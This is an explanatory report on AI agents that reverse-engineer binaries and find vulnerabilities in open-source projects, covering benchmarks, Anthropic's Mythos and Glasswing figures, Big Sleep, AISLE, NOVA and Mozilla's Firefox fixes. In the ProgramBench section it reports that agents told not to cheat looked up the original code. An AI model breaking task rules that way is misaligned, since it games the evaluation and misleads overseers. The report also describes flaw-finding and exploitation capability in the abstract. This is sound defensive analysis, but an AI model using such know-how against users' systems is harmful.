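# AI agents that reverse-engineer and find flaws in open-source software, and how to study them safely

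## What is there to reverse-engineer when the source code is public?

Open-source software has source code that anyone may read, change and redistribute under its licence. Its maintainers, often volunteers, review changes and fix defects. Reverse engineering means working out what a program does, and how, from a form that does not state this, usually the machine code that a computer runs. Researchers now give both kinds of work to AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps by running tools such as a shell, a compiler or a debugger. A program called a scaffold gives the model these tools, along with instructions, a workspace and limits.

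Whether public source code can be reverse-engineered depends partly on how the term is defined. *Reveree* (2026), a study of reverse-engineering agents, defines reverse engineering as recovering a program's structure and behaviour from its compiled form, without the source. That definition excludes studying public source code. An older usage, from software maintenance, covers any analysis that identifies the parts of a system and how they fit together, usually starting from the source code.

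Source code determines what the machine will do, but it may not record what the programmer intended, and security flaws lie where the two differ. The machine runs a compiled build, which its owner may receive without the source. Four separate tasks therefore remain: reading source to find where behaviour departs from intent, recovering the meaning of a compiled build, working back from a public fix to the flaw it repairs, and rebuilding a program from its observed behaviour.

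### A small parser

Suppose that an open-source program, here capread, prints the captions that people store with their photographs. A caption file begins with a number, the length of the caption in bytes, and the caption follows. The program loads the file into memory, reads the number and prints that many bytes:

```c
len = read_u16(buf);         /* length field */
print_bytes(buf + 2, len);   /* caption */
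```

An ordinary file gives the number 12 for a 12-byte caption, but a damaged or malicious file may give 5,000 for a caption of the same length. Because capread doesn't compare the number with the caption's actual length, it prints the caption and then tries to print the next 4,988 bytes of its own memory. This hardly matters on a private laptop. But if a website runs capread on its visitors' uploads, those bytes may include another visitor's data. The defect is then a vulnerability, which means it lets someone make the program do something its security rules forbid.

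The short file with the oversized number is a proof of concept, an input that shows the vulnerability is real. An exploit uses the vulnerability to gain something, such as another visitor's password, and turning a proof of concept into an exploit can take a lot of work. The flaw is a zero-day until the maintainers fix it, whether or not they know about it. Researchers who find a zero-day usually practise coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maintainers privately and publishing only after a fix or an agreed delay. Once the fix is public, the flaw becomes an n-day, still present on every machine whose owner has not installed the update.

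### The source and the compiled build

A reader of capread's source has the names, the comments and the order of events, and can see that `len` comes from the file and is not checked afterward. But the reader has to supply the rule that the code breaks, because the source doesn't state that a caption printer should never print memory from outside the caption. Finding the flaw is easy when only two lines are involved. In a large project, the length might pass through a dozen functions in several source files, any of which could check it, so the reader must follow it through all of them before calling the code flawed.

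Public code can therefore go a long time without anyone understanding it well enough to find its flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that the AI developer Anthropic ran on its own model. The flaws the model found included one, since patched, that had remained for 27 years in the public source code of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

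The established way to find such flaws without reading all the code is fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing alone can miss capread's flaw, because reading past the end of a caption often causes no crash when the neighbouring memory exists and the program has permission to read it. So testers build a test version of the program with a sanitizer, a tool that reports invalid memory use when it happens. A fuzzer and sanitizer together would catch capread's flaw if the fuzzer generated a file with the wrong number in it.

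An agent can use the same tools, but it starts by guessing where a flaw might be. Carlini and colleagues used a simple scaffold that put a project and its source code in a container without internet access, and the prompt amounted to asking the model to find a vulnerability. In a typical attempt, the model read the code, guessed at a flaw, ran the program to test the guess, and then either wrote a bug report or concluded that there was nothing to report. For memory errors, the sanitizer then served as an oracle, an automatic check that decides whether an agent's result is correct. The sanitizer doesn't detect mistakes in the rules for who may log in, so somebody has to judge those another way. Even a confirmed crash needs triage, which means checking whether a reported flaw is real, new and serious.

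Compilation takes away most of what the source reader had. The compiler turns capread into a binary, the machine-code form of the program, and the developer may strip it, which removes the names of functions and variables. Analysts then use a decompiler, a tool that translates machine code back into something like source. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) observed this step in every agent system that it examined. For the two lines above, the result might be:

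```c
uVar1 = FUN_00101240(param_1);
FUN_00101390(param_1 + 2, uVar1);
```

The binary still contains the flaw, but the words that made it visible are gone. The analyst has to open both functions and work out that one reads a number and the other prints before asking whether a check is missing. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) treats reverse engineering as a separate skill because an analyst must know what a binary does before reasoning about its vulnerabilities.

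The capread binary is worth examining even though the source is public. A manufacturer that builds capread into a router ships machine code, and a buyer who wants to know whether the router contains the flawed version may have nothing else to examine. The manufacturer may also have altered the code first, in which case the public source differs slightly from the program in the router.

A model that is good at finding flaws in source code is not necessarily good at analysing binaries. Spence and colleagues wrote 19 programs from scratch and kept them private to avoid contamination, the presence of a test's target or answer in a model's training data. A model that recognises a famous program can skip working out what it is for. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, both strong at source-code security, fully solved 31.5% and 26.9% of the graded binaries, respectively. OpenAI's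 GPT-6 Astra reached a pass@4 of 99.2%, where pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Astra's result shows that agents can reverse-engineer binaries, but it isn't directly comparable with the other two because it comes from tests without a spending cap or safeguards, the refusals, filters and access rules by which a developer limits harmful use of a model.

Agents handle binaries differently from people. In the same tests, stripping the names badly hurt the agents' performance, while compiler optimisation, a long-standing obstacle for human analysts, barely affected it. Spence and colleagues suggest that agents depend more on words left in the program than on reasoning about its instructions. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) compared nine models with human analysts on two small challenges and found that people kept returning to the same functions, while strong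 agents jumped around the program, fetching a lot of code and seldom rereading it. Results from two small programs are weak evidence of how agents would handle a router's firmware, and the paper leaves open whether fetching so much code can scale.

Recovering source code from a binary can also help find flaws. Carlini and colleagues had their model reconstruct plausible source code from stripped, closed-source binaries, then asked it to look for vulnerabilities in the reconstruction and check them against the original binaries.

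### The fix and the running program

The maintainers of capread repair it with one line, placed before the print:

```c
if (len > bytes_left) return ERROR;
```

Unlike the flawed version, this line shows that the number can exceed the bytes available and that someone thought this worth preventing. A reader who would have missed the flaw in the original two lines can now infer it from the repair. Carlini and colleagues call a patch "a roadmap to the bug". In an open-source project the patch is public, so both users who have not yet installed the update and people who want to attack them can read it.

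The same inference is possible from the old and new binaries alone, but it takes more effort. *Patch2Vuln* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested this on 20 pairs of Ubuntu Linux packages, each containing an open-source program before and after a security update, and on five control pairs with no security fix. The agent, running on GPT-5.5, could not see the source patch, the security notice, the changelog or the web. In a pair like this, capread's fix would appear as a new comparison inside one function, perhaps among hundreds that differ between the two builds. A ranking program therefore put functions with new length checks and similar changes first, before the model saw any of them.

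The agent located the security-relevant function in 10 of the 20 pairs, gave an acceptable type of cause in 11, and claimed no vulnerability in the five controls. In six of the pairs it missed, the comparison or ranking step had already dropped the right function, so the score reflects the surrounding tools as much as the model. David and Gervais asked for an explanation that a person could check, not an attack. The agent's own tests of its explanations were the weak part. They produced a visible difference between old and new versions in only two cases, both involving the network tool tcpdump, and caused no crashes.

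Someone without the source code might want to write a replacement for capread using only its manual and a copy of the program that they may run but not open. They would soon learn the format by running the program on ordinary files. If they happened to try a short file with a large number, stray characters might appear after the caption, and they would know that something was wrong but not where. They could just as easily never try such a file. A replacement written in a language that checks lengths automatically could match capread on every ordinary file and lack the flaw.

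*SpecFirst* (2026) defines this task formally. The target program *P* always gives the same output for the same input. The agent receives documentation *D* and an execute-only binary *B*, and must write a program that reproduces *P*'s behaviour, in any language and with any internal design. Hidden tests then compare the two programs. A variant in *SWE-Recreation* (2026) replaces the command line with an application's ordinary user interface, which the agent must explore much as a person would.

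In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) built 200 such tasks from open-source projects, ranging from small command-line tools to the video library FFmpeg and the database SQLite. None of the nine models they tried passed every test on any task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. These results date from May 2026, so they don't include later models.

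In a side experiment, Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat. For three of the four, a panel of model judges flagged between 20% and 36% of the tasks for cheating, mostly because the agent had looked up the original code. The judges often disagreed, so the exact rates are uncertain, but Yang and colleagues concluded that agents should not have internet access during these tasks. The task rules in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) also forbid using decompilers, disassemblers and tracing tools on the supplied program. Under these restrictions, rebuilding a program tests how well an agent can learn about it from the outside, which is reverse engineering only in the wider sense of the term.

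### Why a flaw in one project matters to others

Capread could do little damage alone, but developers usually build open-source code into other programs. The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, wrote in June 2026 that it would be hard to name any everyday software or website that does not rely on open-source code somewhere. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, had much the same cause as capread's flaw. It let attackers read a program's private memory in 64-kilobyte chunks, including secret keys and passwords, according to *OpenSSL 'Heartbleed' vulnerability (CVE-2014-0160)*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in the logging library Log4j, could give an attacker broad control of a system. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) found that developers had embedded the library in thousands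 of other packages and that no one had a list of where.

Without a list of the libraries in its software, an organisation has to reverse-engineer that software to find out whether it needs a fix that already exists. Log4j's maintainers published a fix within weeks of the private report of the flaw, but every organisation still had to find out which of its systems contained the library. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, expected vulnerable copies to remain in systems for perhaps a decade or longer. MITRE's *Log4Shell and Endemic Vulnerabilities in Open Source Libraries* (2022) estimated that the flaw affected potentially thousands of applications, including commercial products.

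For the same reason, a capable agent is useful to both defenders and attackers. A maintainer who hears about capread's flaw will want the proof-of-concept file to check that the report is true and, later, that the repair works, while an attacker will want the same file as a starting point. Administrators can compare two versions of a package to learn what an update protects against, and intruders can do the same to learn what still works on machines without the update. Security researchers call this dual use. Tests of agents are also dual use, because a benchmark that identifies the best auditor also identifies a promising tool for attack.

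Carlini and colleagues report that the general improvements that made their model better at patching vulnerabilities also made it better at exploiting them, although Anthropic had not trained it specifically for either. They expect language models to favour defenders in the end, after a transition that may be rough. They draw this hope partly from fuzzers, which raised similar fears when they first came into wide use and were adopted by attackers, but now help defend open-source projects. The forecast comes from a company that sells such models. The comparison is also weakened by the fact that a fuzzer produces a crash and leaves the rest to a person, whereas the model in these tests went on to write working exploits.

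Anyone deciding how to use or limit these agents needs to know how much they can do with source code, compiled programs and public fixes. Researchers need a safe way to find this out, because the most convincing proof that an agent can attack a program is a working attack.

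## Can agents find unknown flaws in real open-source projects?

Agents have been finding unknown flaws in widely used open-source projects since at least 2024, and maintainers have confirmed and fixed many of them. The total number is harder to establish. Most of the large figures come from companies that sell the models or the search systems, and most of the flaws they count are still secret because no fix exists yet.

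Testing agents on zero-days, or previously unknown flaws, rules out contamination because the flaws cannot have appeared in the model's training data. Carlini and colleagues gave this as a reason for moving from benchmarks of old flaws to real projects, and added that maintainers can then fix whatever the agent finds. The drawback is that researchers can check the flaws an agent reports but cannot count the ones it missed, because there is no complete list of a project's flaws.

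### Early finds in SQLite and OpenSSL

In October 2024 Google announced that Big Sleep, an agent developed by its security team Project Zero and its AI laboratory DeepMind, had found a memory error in the database SQLite. Google Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public case of an agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software.

The team gave the agent a recent change to SQLite's code and the developers' note on it, then asked whether the current version still contained a related problem. Human researchers call this variant analysis. It is narrower than an unguided search of all of SQLite because it relies on the fact that one mistake in a program often has a similar one nearby.

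SQLite numbers the columns of each table and uses −1 as a special value for the row's identifier. One function treated −1 as an ordinary column number, which in a normal build could make the program write to memory just before the start of a small array.

The agent, running on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, found this mistake while testing a different idea about how the recent change handled conditions in a query. Its first test failed because this build lacked a required extension, so the agent searched the source for a built-in feature to use instead. The new test crashed the program in a function the agent had not been targeting. Google Project Zero noticed that the agent had been vague about the flaw until then. Running the program evidently mattered as much as reading the source, since the agent explained the flaw accurately once it had the crash to work from.

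Fuzzers had missed the flaw partly because the existing setups either left out the component that contained it or used an older version of the function. The team then ran a fuzzer with a suitable setup for 150 CPU-hours and still did not find it. Even so, Google Project Zero thought that a fuzzer designed for this target would probably have done at least as well as the agent. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day they heard of it, before it reached an official release.

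In July 2025, Google also credited Big Sleep with finding a critical SQLite flaw that Google said only attackers had known about, The Record reported in *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*. A later list gave twenty new flaws it had found, in projects including FFmpeg and the image library ImageMagick, according to Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source*.

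Findings in OpenSSL are a clearer sign of how far agents had come by the end of that year. OpenSSL's security release of January 27, 2026 disclosed twelve zero-days, all of which the security company AISLE had found with its AI system during the previous autumn and winter. In *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, Schneier (2026) quotes AISLE's claim that it found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws with a 2025 number in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). OpenSSL is among the most closely examined open-source projects, and AISLE made these discoveries months before Anthropic announced its own results.

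### The search loop

In tests from April 2026, Anthropic ran a model called Claude Mythos Preview in an isolated container with a project and its source code. Before searching, the model rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1. A file that reads raw data from the internet or checks who is logging in gets a 5. capread's parser would rank near the top because it reads files that strangers upload.

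The researchers then start many agents at once, working down the list from the highest-rated files. Each agent focuses on a different file, because hundreds of copies of the same model would otherwise tend to report the same flaw. An agent may test a guess about a flaw several times, adding its own debugging code where that helps, before it writes a report or gives up.

Carlini and colleagues trust the sanitizer's reports of memory errors because of an earlier test with a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.6. In that test, Anthropic sent 112 Firefox bugs to the browser's developers, and all were real.

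A separate agent reviews the finished report to judge whether the flaw is real and interesting, and filters out flaws that would affect almost nobody. Human specialists then check the most severe findings before Anthropic tells the maintainers.

The loop has weak points that its designers could not fully remove. If the model rates a file 1, the loop searches that file last, even if it contains a flaw. The reviewing agent runs on the same model as the agent that wrote the report, so the two may share misunderstandings. Carlini and colleagues also concentrated on memory errors, partly because these are easy to verify, so their best evidence covers only one class of flaw.

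### Two old flaws

The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD shows that the loop can find a flaw spread over several pieces of code that each look harmless. The flaw was in the operating system's handling of TCP, the protocol that numbers the data sent between two machines so that the receiver can report what has arrived. In 1998, OpenBSD added an option that lets a receiver with data missing from the middle report which ranges it has. The sender keeps a list of the gaps, called holes. With each new report, it shrinks or deletes holes as they are filled, and adds any new hole to the end of the list.

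OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported range was plausible but did not check the start. On its own, this hardly matters, because a receiver that claims to have bytes from before the beginning of the data has the same effect as one that claims everything from the beginning.

The code also mishandled the list. If a single report deleted the only hole and also called for a new one, the code tried to attach the new hole to an entry that no longer existed, and the machine crashed. This looked harmless too, because no report should be able to do both. The start of the range would have to be at or before the hole and also after the highest byte the receiver had already acknowledged, which comes after the hole.

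TCP's numbers, however, wrap around like the hours on a clock. OpenBSD decided which of two numbers came first by subtracting one from the other and looking at the sign, which is like finding the shorter way around the clock. This works for numbers that are close together, as genuine ones always are. But on a clock, 8 is five hours before 1 and four hours after 4. In the same way, a start far from both the hole and the last acknowledged byte could count as before the hole and after that byte. OpenBSD accepted such a start because the check was missing.

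An attacker could therefore repeatedly crash any OpenBSD machine that answered TCP connections. To find the flaw, a reader had to connect the missing check to a branch of the code that seemed unreachable, then notice that the comparison guarding that branch could give a contradictory answer. None of these facts alone gave much reason to look further. A fuzzer would have had to hit the right combination of numbers by chance.

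Carlini and colleagues put the cost of about 1,000 runs on OpenBSD at under $20,000. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed, so the cost of the whole search is the better measure. The search also produced several dozen other findings, so the average finding cost a few hundred dollars, though this flaw was the most critical. A second search might miss it. If each run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the flaw, another thousand runs would miss it with probability (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000, or about 37%. This is only a rough estimate, because the agents concentrated on different files and the real chance varied from run to run.

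The FFmpeg flaw, by contrast, was in one of the most heavily fuzzed projects in the world. H.264, a common video format, divides each frame into slices, and FFmpeg's decoder keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to. Entries in the table can go up to 65,535, and the code uses that value to mean that a block doesn't belong to any slice yet. The counter that numbers the slices has no such limit, so in a frame with enough slices, one real slice gets the number that means "none". The decoder then treats an empty position outside the picture as part of that slice and writes outside its allocated memory.

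As in SQLite, the code failed to distinguish a number with a special meaning from ordinary numbers. The mistake dates from 2003, and a reorganisation of the code in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Ordinary videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so a fuzzer that makes small changes to them is unlikely to produce a frame with tens of thousands.

Yet the flaw that had escaped so much testing was not very dangerous. It let an attacker write only a few bytes in the wrong place, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. A flaw's age is a poor measure of the harm it could do. The search, which took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000, also found other FFmpeg vulnerabilities that the researchers considered important.

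### How many of the findings are real?

Anthropic next ran the model on open-source projects, alongside Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected companies and open-source developers access to Mythos Preview when it was not publicly available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, gives the first totals. The model had searched more than 1,000 projects and reported 23,019 vulnerabilities, 6,202 of which it rated high or critical.

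Those are the model's own estimates. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 1,587 to be real, or 90.6%, and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical, or 62.4%. Anthropic applied that last rate to all 6,202 and concluded that the search was on course to have surfaced nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities:

6,202 × (1,094 / 1,752) ≈ 3,873

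The calculation assumes that the 4,450 findings still waiting for review will hold up as often as the 1,752 already reviewed. If those 1,752 were a random sample, the result would be accurate to within about 150 either way. But Anthropic sends the most severe findings to its reviewers first, and if those are also the most convincing, the rest will hold up less often. If they hold up only half as often, the total falls to about 2,500. The estimate also errs in the other direction because it leaves out the 16,817 findings that the model rated medium or low, some of which a reviewer might rate higher.

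An earlier extrapolation gives some reason for caution. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that contractors had reviewed 198 findings and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. If this held for the rest, they reasoned, there would be over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity. By May, reviewers had rated only 69% of the real flaws among those 1,752 as high or critical, although the model had rated all of them that way. The two percentages measure slightly different things, but the first 198 findings seem to have made the model's severity ratings look more accurate than they were.

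The totals have since grown a good deal. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records how many flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers by May 22, and Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for November 2, which also cover other Claude models.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | 1,752 (high or critical only) | 6,376 (all ratings) |
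| Share judged real | 90.6% | 94.2% |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects with a reported flaw | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

A candidate in this table is any distinct crash or hypothesis that a model produced, before anyone has checked it. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the share judged real includes flaws that were already reported and flaws that the maintainers do not intend to fix, for instance because no attacker could normally reach the code, so a real finding is not necessarily new or dangerous. Of the 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers, 3,225 were sent directly without outside review, and Anthropic warns that these may include false positives. It considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

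Anthropic also lowered three of its totals between October and November, including the number of flaws reported to maintainers, after discovering that many reports duplicated its other findings.

### Checks from outside

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, compares Anthropic's claims with its public ledger about five months into the project. The ledger then listed 202 findings as fixed and 247 as withdrawn or duplicate, so the article questions Anthropic's claim at the time that 91.4% of findings were real. But a withdrawn finding may still be a real flaw, which weakens the comparison. Anthropic also withdraws an entry when the flaw was already known or when an edit to the report creates a new entry.

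Garrity's comparison of severity ratings casts more doubt on the count of severe vulnerabilities. Among the findings that both the model and the maintainers rated, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers know how people use their software, and they had no stake in Anthropic's totals. Only some maintainers publish a rating, so the gap may differ across the whole set, but the headline count depends heavily on who assigned the severity. Using maintainers' ratings for the nearly 3,900 as well would probably shrink that number further.

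He also found that Anthropic's dashboard gave 421 patched flaws when the ledger showed 202. In 18 cases, the maintainers had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Somebody else may have found these flaws first, which would make them poor examples of discovery, though still fair evidence that the model had identified real flaws.

Bruce Schneier, the security writer who had praised AISLE's work on OpenSSL, complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the Glasswing vulnerabilities had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust claims it would not document. Anthropic responds to this kind of objection by saying that publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would put the software's users at risk. In the meantime, it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each report. When the report comes out, anyone can check that the text matches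 the fingerprint. A match shows that Anthropic had written the report by the time the fingerprint appeared, but not that the flaw is real.

The growing list of publicly documented flaws is better evidence. By November, maintainers and other authorities had issued 230 CVE records for the programme's findings. Those already published cover software including the Linux kernel, the web server nginx, OpenSSL, the database PostgreSQL and the office suite LibreOffice. Outsiders can read these records and look for the fixes in the projects' code. The records show that the model finds real flaws in important software, but not that the tens of thousands of unchecked candidates are equally good.

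Results for a single project can differ greatly from the overall rate, as they did for curl, a tool and library for transferring data. Its lead developer, Stenberg (2026), stressed in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that Mythos had found only one. Mythos Preview had produced five findings, which Garrity breaks down as three false positives, one ordinary bug and one confirmed vulnerability. Five findings are far too few to overturn a rate based on thousands, but the person judging them knew the code better than any contractor could.

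A short list of findings is weak evidence that a project is safe. The Mythos scan found few flaws in curl, but a community effort that followed it led to a release with fixes for 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium and 14 of low severity, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. One of them was 25 years old. Even when most reports are correct, they may not be worth a maintainer's time. In another AI scan, Stenberg found that 41 of 45 findings identified problems, but these were mostly theoretical and so trivial that he wondered whether to keep taking part.

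### What Mozilla fixed in Firefox

Mozilla's Firefox figures avoid some of these problems, because Mozilla maintains the code and counts the bugs it has fixed. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with the usual 20 to 30 a month in 2025. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, the model identified 271 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150, of which Mozilla rated 180 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

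Outside researchers had reported 41 of the 423. Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself, about a third with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third with older methods such as fuzzing. Language models therefore account for roughly 345 of the 423, or about four in five.

Mozilla rates a bug "high" if ordinary browsing could trigger it. It bases the rating on the type of crash and does not try to build an exploit. The 180 bugs rated high are serious, and Mozilla was right to fix them, but an attacker would usually need to combine several to take over a computer, because Firefox runs each website's code in a sandbox, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the machine.

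Better methods also contributed to the increase. Anthropic points out that Mythos Preview led to over ten times as many fixes in Firefox 150 as Claude Opus 4.6 had in Firefox 148. Between those releases, Mozilla had built its own scaffold on top of its fuzzing system, with many virtual machines that each searched one file, and had added steps to remove duplicates and send bugs to the right engineers. Mozilla credits both the better models and the better methods. A few years earlier, it had asked older models such as GPT-4 to find flaws only by reading code, but gave up because of false positives. The scaffold solved that problem by making the agent produce a test that ran.

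Some of the fixes concern flaws that fuzzers are unlikely to find. In one, an attacker who already controlled a sandboxed process could send an image to Firefox's more privileged main process, which would then decode it. This causes no crash for a fuzzer to detect. The main process should not accept work from a source it cannot trust, and to spot the flaw the agent has to understand which parts of the browser are supposed to trust which others.

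Mozilla also examined the agents' failed attacks. Outside researchers had escaped the sandbox several times by tampering with shared objects in the main process, so Mozilla had made those objects unchangeable. Its engineers saw in the logs that the agents repeatedly tried the same route and failed. Redesigning a weak part of a program can evidently stop agents from using a whole class of flaws, including ones that nobody has found.

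The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reported that Mozilla thought an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs it had seen. But no human team had found so many so quickly.

Public records give a very different impression of the scale because one CVE number can cover many bugs. Mozilla groups the bugs it finds internally, and for Firefox 150 it put 316 of them under three CVE numbers. When VulnCheck searched the CVE records in April, it found 40 that credited Anthropic's researchers and one that explicitly credited Glasswing. A count of CVE numbers is easy to check but can miss hundreds of fixes, while a company's own count may include findings that no maintainer would accept.

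### Flaws that do not crash

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, searched more projects than Anthropic and found mostly different kinds of flaws. Its system, NOVA, runs several models together. One set of agents reads the code and suggests possible flaws, another writes a proof of concept for each, and others rerun it in a clean environment and try to refute the finding. People do only the final review. Zou (2026) reports in *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* that NOVA confirmed 14,090 vulnerabilities in 3,915 projects in two months.

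Only 8% of these flaws were of the kinds that fuzzers find well: memory errors, calculation errors and resource exhaustion. The other 92% included missing permission checks, file paths that lead outside the permitted folder, and programs running untrusted input as code. Sanitizers don't detect flaws like these, so the oracle has to be a test that shows, for example, one user reading another user's file, and someone has to decide beforehand that this is forbidden.

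The 92% is partly due to the choice of projects. Memory errors occur mainly in C and C++, and only 39 of the 3,915 projects were written in those languages. Another 3,833 were written in Go or JavaScript, which prevent most memory errors. The same agents would have found a different mix of flaws in a set of mostly C projects. The result shows that agents can find such flaws in large numbers, but not that they are better at finding them than at finding memory errors.

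The projects averaged 3.6 findings each, but the results were uneven. The 82 projects in other languages, many of them large web applications and servers, had 7,973 findings, more than half of the total of 14,090. Seventeen PHP projects alone had 2,740, or about 160 each, while the typical small JavaScript package had one or two. NOVA also recorded 4,141 cases in which an application could reach a flaw in a package that it uses. If the total includes these cases, it counts some flaws several times.

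Zou checked the findings against public records and found only 85 that others had already published, most of them in the weeks after NOVA discovered them. He infers that many organisations are now searching the same software. An overlap of 0.6% could equally mean that there are so many flaws that separate searches rarely find the same ones, or that NOVA counts as vulnerabilities some things that others would not report. Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right, because Zou's account of the results names none of the scanned projects. Palo Alto Networks also uses the article to promote a product that protects customers from unpatched flaws, so it has an interest in there being many. For now, NOVA's total is a company's claim supported by a sensible procedure, and Mozilla's smaller number is stronger evidence.

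Agents can also find serious flaws of this kind. One of the flaws Anthropic found, now patched, was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. According to Anthropic, it would have let an attacker forge the certificate a browser uses to recognise a website, so that a fake bank page looked genuine.

### Does it take a restricted model?

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release because it feared misuse. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, whose company AISLE offers a competing system, tested whether small, cheap models could have found the same flaws. He isolated the function that contained a flaw Anthropic had found in the operating system FreeBSD, explained how the function receives data from the network, and asked eight models to assess it. All eight found the flaw, which closely resembles capread's: the code copies data into a fixed-size space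 without checking that the data fit.

The models' results differed on the OpenBSD flaw. One freely downloadable model, GPT-OSS-120b, worked out the whole chain, including the contradictory comparison. Another, Qwen3 32B, called the OpenBSD code robust, although it had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly. Fort concluded that skill at this work does not rise smoothly with a model's size or price, and that the system around the model matters more than the model.

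Critics objected that Fort had done the hardest part for the models. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* points out that the models were told which code to look at and given hints about what kind of flaw to look for. Mythos Preview had started with an entire operating system. Fort acknowledged from the beginning that his tests did not cover searching a whole project, and argued that a good scaffold would narrow the search anyway.

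In a follow-up test that exposed a more serious weakness, Fort gave six models the FreeBSD function before and after its repair, three times each. They reported a flaw in the faulty version in all 18 runs, but also in the repaired version in 12 of 18. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* took this as a sign of very poor discrimination. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. In a project with 3,000 sound functions and one faulty one, a false alarm rate of two-thirds would produce 2,000 wrong reports alongside one correct one. The rate should be lower on ordinary code, since a newly repaired function still looks suspicious, but the example shows why detecting flaws in isolated snippets is a poor measure of what an agent can find.

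AISLE then ran small models over whole codebases with a program called nano-analyzer. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the program repeatedly detected the same FreeBSD flaw, even with a model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. AISLE knew about this flaw when it built the program, so the new FreeBSD bugs that the program found and maintainers confirmed are better evidence. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* compares the public records of AISLE and Anthropic. It counts three CVEs for each company in the same FreeBSD release cycle, and five for AISLE and one for Anthropic in OpenSSL's April 2026 release. AISLE had already reported Anthropic's one OpenSSL flaw, an overlap that VulnCheck also noticed. These numbers are small and a competitor selected them, but the maintainers' credits behind them are public.

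Stronger models find more flaws when given the same task. Carlini and colleagues ran three models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source projects. Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest kinds, and Mythos Preview caused 595. In Unit 42's comparison on 14 projects, the most productive model found 235 confirmed vulnerabilities and the least productive found 139.

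In the same comparison, the best model found 235 vulnerabilities, including 185 that no other model found, and the weakest found 139, including 93 that no other model found. Even after a maintainer fixes everything one model reports, both the maintainer and potential attackers should therefore expect a different model to find more.

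## Can they work from the compiled program, and how much does source code help?

The strongest agents can now work out what most compiled programs of moderate size do. Many other models still fail, and most fail on programs deliberately protected against analysis. Agents find more flaws when they have source code, but the gain was modest when researchers tested them with and without it on the same apps.

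### What compilation removes

A compiler keeps what the machine needs to run a program and drops much of what helps people read it. It removes the comments, and it can remove the names too, because the compiled instructions refer to each value by its memory address or processor register. It also removes the types. In capread's source, `len` is a two-byte number and `buf` is a series of bytes, but the binary has only instructions that move bytes from one place to another.

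An optimising compiler also rearranges the code. It may copy a short function such as `read_u16` into every place that calls it, so that the function no longer exists on its own. If the developer links the program statically, the binary also includes the library code that the program uses, and capread's few functions may be among thousands that other people wrote.

Agents and human analysts use the same three tools to work out what a compiled program does. A disassembler lists the machine instructions accurately, but the list is long and the reader still has to work out what the instructions achieve together. A decompiler infers the loops, conditions and variables behind the instructions. It can get them wrong, so David and Gervais (2026) told the agents they tested in *CrackMeBench* to treat decompiler output as a hypothesis. A debugger runs the program, pauses it at a chosen point and shows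 the values in memory.

To make sense of capread's two decompiled lines, an agent would first open the unnamed function `FUN_00101240`, which might contain a single line:

```c
return p[0] | (p[1] << 8);
```

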